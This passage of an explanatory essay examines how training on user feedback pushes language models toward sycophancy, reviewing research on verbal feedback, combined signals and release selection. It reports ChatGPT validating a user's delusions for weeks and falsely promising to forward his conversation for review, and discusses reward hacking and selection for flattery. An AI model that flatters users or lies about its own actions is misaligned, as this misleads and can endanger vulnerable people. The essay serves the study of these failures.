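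Training on shopping also did little to reduce sycophancy on a separate test, where the rate was 68.5% for the original model, 70.0% after training on immediate feedback and 66.7% after training on later feedback. Truthfulness improved more clearly.

A simulator could work through the café's first-year accounts and show the owner the loss. The owner would then probably prefer the candid answer. A simulator that missed the error would show a thriving café and reward the praise, but the assistant could not encourage the simulator's mistake by sounding more enthusiastic.

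### Learning from words instead of a score

Even when people are asked to judge an answer later, their judgment usually still becomes a number. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become a score of 0.8, although they call for different changes.

Their method keeps the feedback in words. One model writes answers and another comments on them. The first model is then trained to reproduce each answer when given the question and the comment, so it learns which answers attract which comments. To get a good answer, the developer supplies a favourable comment in advance, such as "accurate and clear", and the model writes an answer that fits it. In a further stage, the model writes answers this way, receives new comments on them and is trained on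 those.

The model learned what the comments meant. On one set of mathematics problems, it got 68.5% right when given a favourable comment and 17.1% when given a very unfavourable one. Across five mathematics tests, the full method averaged 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning on scores from the same commenting model. Results were only 2.5 percentage points lower with comments in the style of ordinary users than with comments in the style of professional reviewers.

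Luo and colleagues suggest that their method avoids reward hacking, because their model was as accurate as the one trained on scores without scoring as highly with the commenting model. Their own mathematics gives a reason for caution. In the ideal case, the method gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × P(desired comment, given the answer)

This gives the same result as RLHF with ln P(desired comment) as the reward. Suppose the café owner would write "How inspiring!" after 40% of flattering answers and 2% of candid ones. Asking for that comment multiplies the odds of flattery relative to candour by 20, so the method still favours flattery even without a numerical reward.

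Reactions in words let a developer ask for something more specific. If the owner would write "Thanks, I had missed that mistake" after 30% of candid answers and 0.1% of flattering ones, asking for answers that would get this comment multiplies the odds of candour over flattery by 300. But the assistant might then learn to invent mistakes, unless someone checked that they were real.

Training on comments can also create a feedback loop. When the desired comments praised concision, short answers earned more of that praise, which made the next answers even shorter and destabilised training. The researchers had to remove comments about length.

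Written feedback has had other successes. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) used it to match a standard reinforcement learning method on summarisation with 20% as many samples. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used existing preference data to train a reward model that produces language instead of a score, which reduced unnecessary refusals and a bias towards long summaries. Neither result concerns flattery, but the second shows that changing how a reward model learns from preferences can correct some of its flaws.

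A written reaction can also become a better pairwise preference. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched 148,715 conversations with ChatGPT for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction and found them in about 13%. Dissatisfaction appeared in about two and a half times as many conversations as satisfaction. When a user complained, GPT-4 summarised what the user had wanted and wrote a new answer to match. The researchers labelled the new answer as preferred and the original as rejected.

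This method uses the reaction to find a failure and the words to explain it. That fits the finding in *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* that comparisons are efficient for general improvement, while language is better for specific problems. When GPT-4 judged the pairs without seeing what the user wanted, it often favoured answers that ignored the user's wishes.

However, the method assumes that users should get what they asked for. The researchers recognised that some wishes are harmful, so they told the model to keep its new answers safe. But if a café owner complained that the candid answer was discouraging, the model would probably write a more encouraging one, and the safety instruction might not stop it from dropping the correction.

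### Do different kinds of feedback correct each other?

Combining several kinds of feedback might cancel out the weaknesses of each. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested this in ten simulated tasks, such as making a robot walk and steering a car. They generated six kinds of feedback from each task's true score, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, and judgments about groups of similar situations.

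Other kinds of feedback often did as well as comparisons, or better. Judgments about groups of situations were usually among the best and held up well when the researchers added errors.

Combining all six kinds of feedback was less successful. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind and averaged the predictions, in one version giving more weight to the models that were more certain. In a task with a running robot, the combination matched the best single kind. In a walking task, it did no better than the single kinds did on average. Early experiments suggested that combining a few well-chosen kinds would work better than combining all six.

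These tests were also easier than real life because the errors were random. Averaging six independent signals reduces random error by about 60%, but if hearts, thumbs and a warm tone of voice are all biased towards flattery, their average will be too.

A developer can also become overconfident by treating signals with a shared cause as independent. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice that reveals something about what a person wants, and in its basic form counts each piece as independent evidence. Suppose a heart and a warm thank-you are each three times as likely after a good answer as after a bad one, and half of all answers are good. If the signals are independent, an answer that gets both is 90% likely to be good. If anyone who gives one always gives the other, the second signal adds no information and the probability is 75%.

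The same paper's more promising suggestion is to learn from which kind of feedback people choose to give. A person who switches a robot off when they could have corrected its path probably considers the problem serious. Likewise, when a user who usually clicks a thumb writes three angry paragraphs, the extra effort suggests that the problem matters to them. Combining signals is most useful when they fail for different reasons, as an accuracy check and a reader's irritation do.

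### Using reactions as a warning

Developers can also leave emotional reactions out of the reward. They could search for conversations in which users seem confused or irritated, have annotators work out what went wrong, and train on the annotators' corrections. Training would then not directly reward the assistant for making users sound pleased, so users' reactions would remain useful for finding problems.

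However, the developer must act on the warnings. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks for nearly a month to believe that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler applied this kind of check to the conversation using OpenAI's own safety tools, which repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely promised to pass the conversation to OpenAI for review.

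Human review is hard to scale. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Developers would also need to read some conversations with very happy users, since people like Brooks do not complain while they believe what the assistant tells them.

Reactions can also act as a reward without being used in training, if a company uses them to decide what to release. Suppose it builds 20 versions of an assistant that vary independently in how much they help users and how much they flatter them. Both qualities follow a bell curve with the same spread, and users' approval is the sum of the two. If the company picks the version with the highest approval, it selects for flattery as well as helpfulness. That version will on average be 1.3 standard deviations above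 a typical version in both. Choosing between only two versions would raise each quality by about 0.4 standard deviations.

OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 update followed this pattern. Engineers built many candidates, and users preferred the one that staff found too flattering. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats selection as a form of optimisation. It suggests limiting the number of candidates or making the choice depend less strictly on their ranking. It also recommends keeping some evidence of quality out of the optimisation so that developers can tell when to stop.

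A company could apply this by using reactions only to block releases. A sharp rise in confusion or irritation would delay a new version, but extra delight would not count in its favour. A flattering version could still pass because it would irritate few people, so the company would also need a test for sycophancy.

### What companies say they optimise for

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users accomplish what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It also says it "changed how we use feedback" after the sycophantic update, but does not explain how.

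OpenAI still watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A single compliment can win a thumbs up more easily than a return visit, but people also return to things that make them dependent. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that a New York Times investigation found OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT to increase use. The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died.

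OpenAI has since begun treating some emotional effects as safety risks. It now trains its model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT, and clinicians help define what is unhealthy, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. A user's affection can therefore be a warning sign, but rewarding heart reactions would always count it as a success. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have also studied how emotional use of chatbots affects well-being.

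OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) discusses the company's rules for model behaviour, which include a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should similarly avoid sycophancy and not encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's interest. These behavioural rules don't show how much weight a thumbs up carries in training. Meta has been more open about wanting engagement, the stated aim of its work on AI characters.

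Published rules also need testing. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is not allowed to suggest it has personal feelings for the user (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). Two months later, the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that some of its promised safeguards did not work as described (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).
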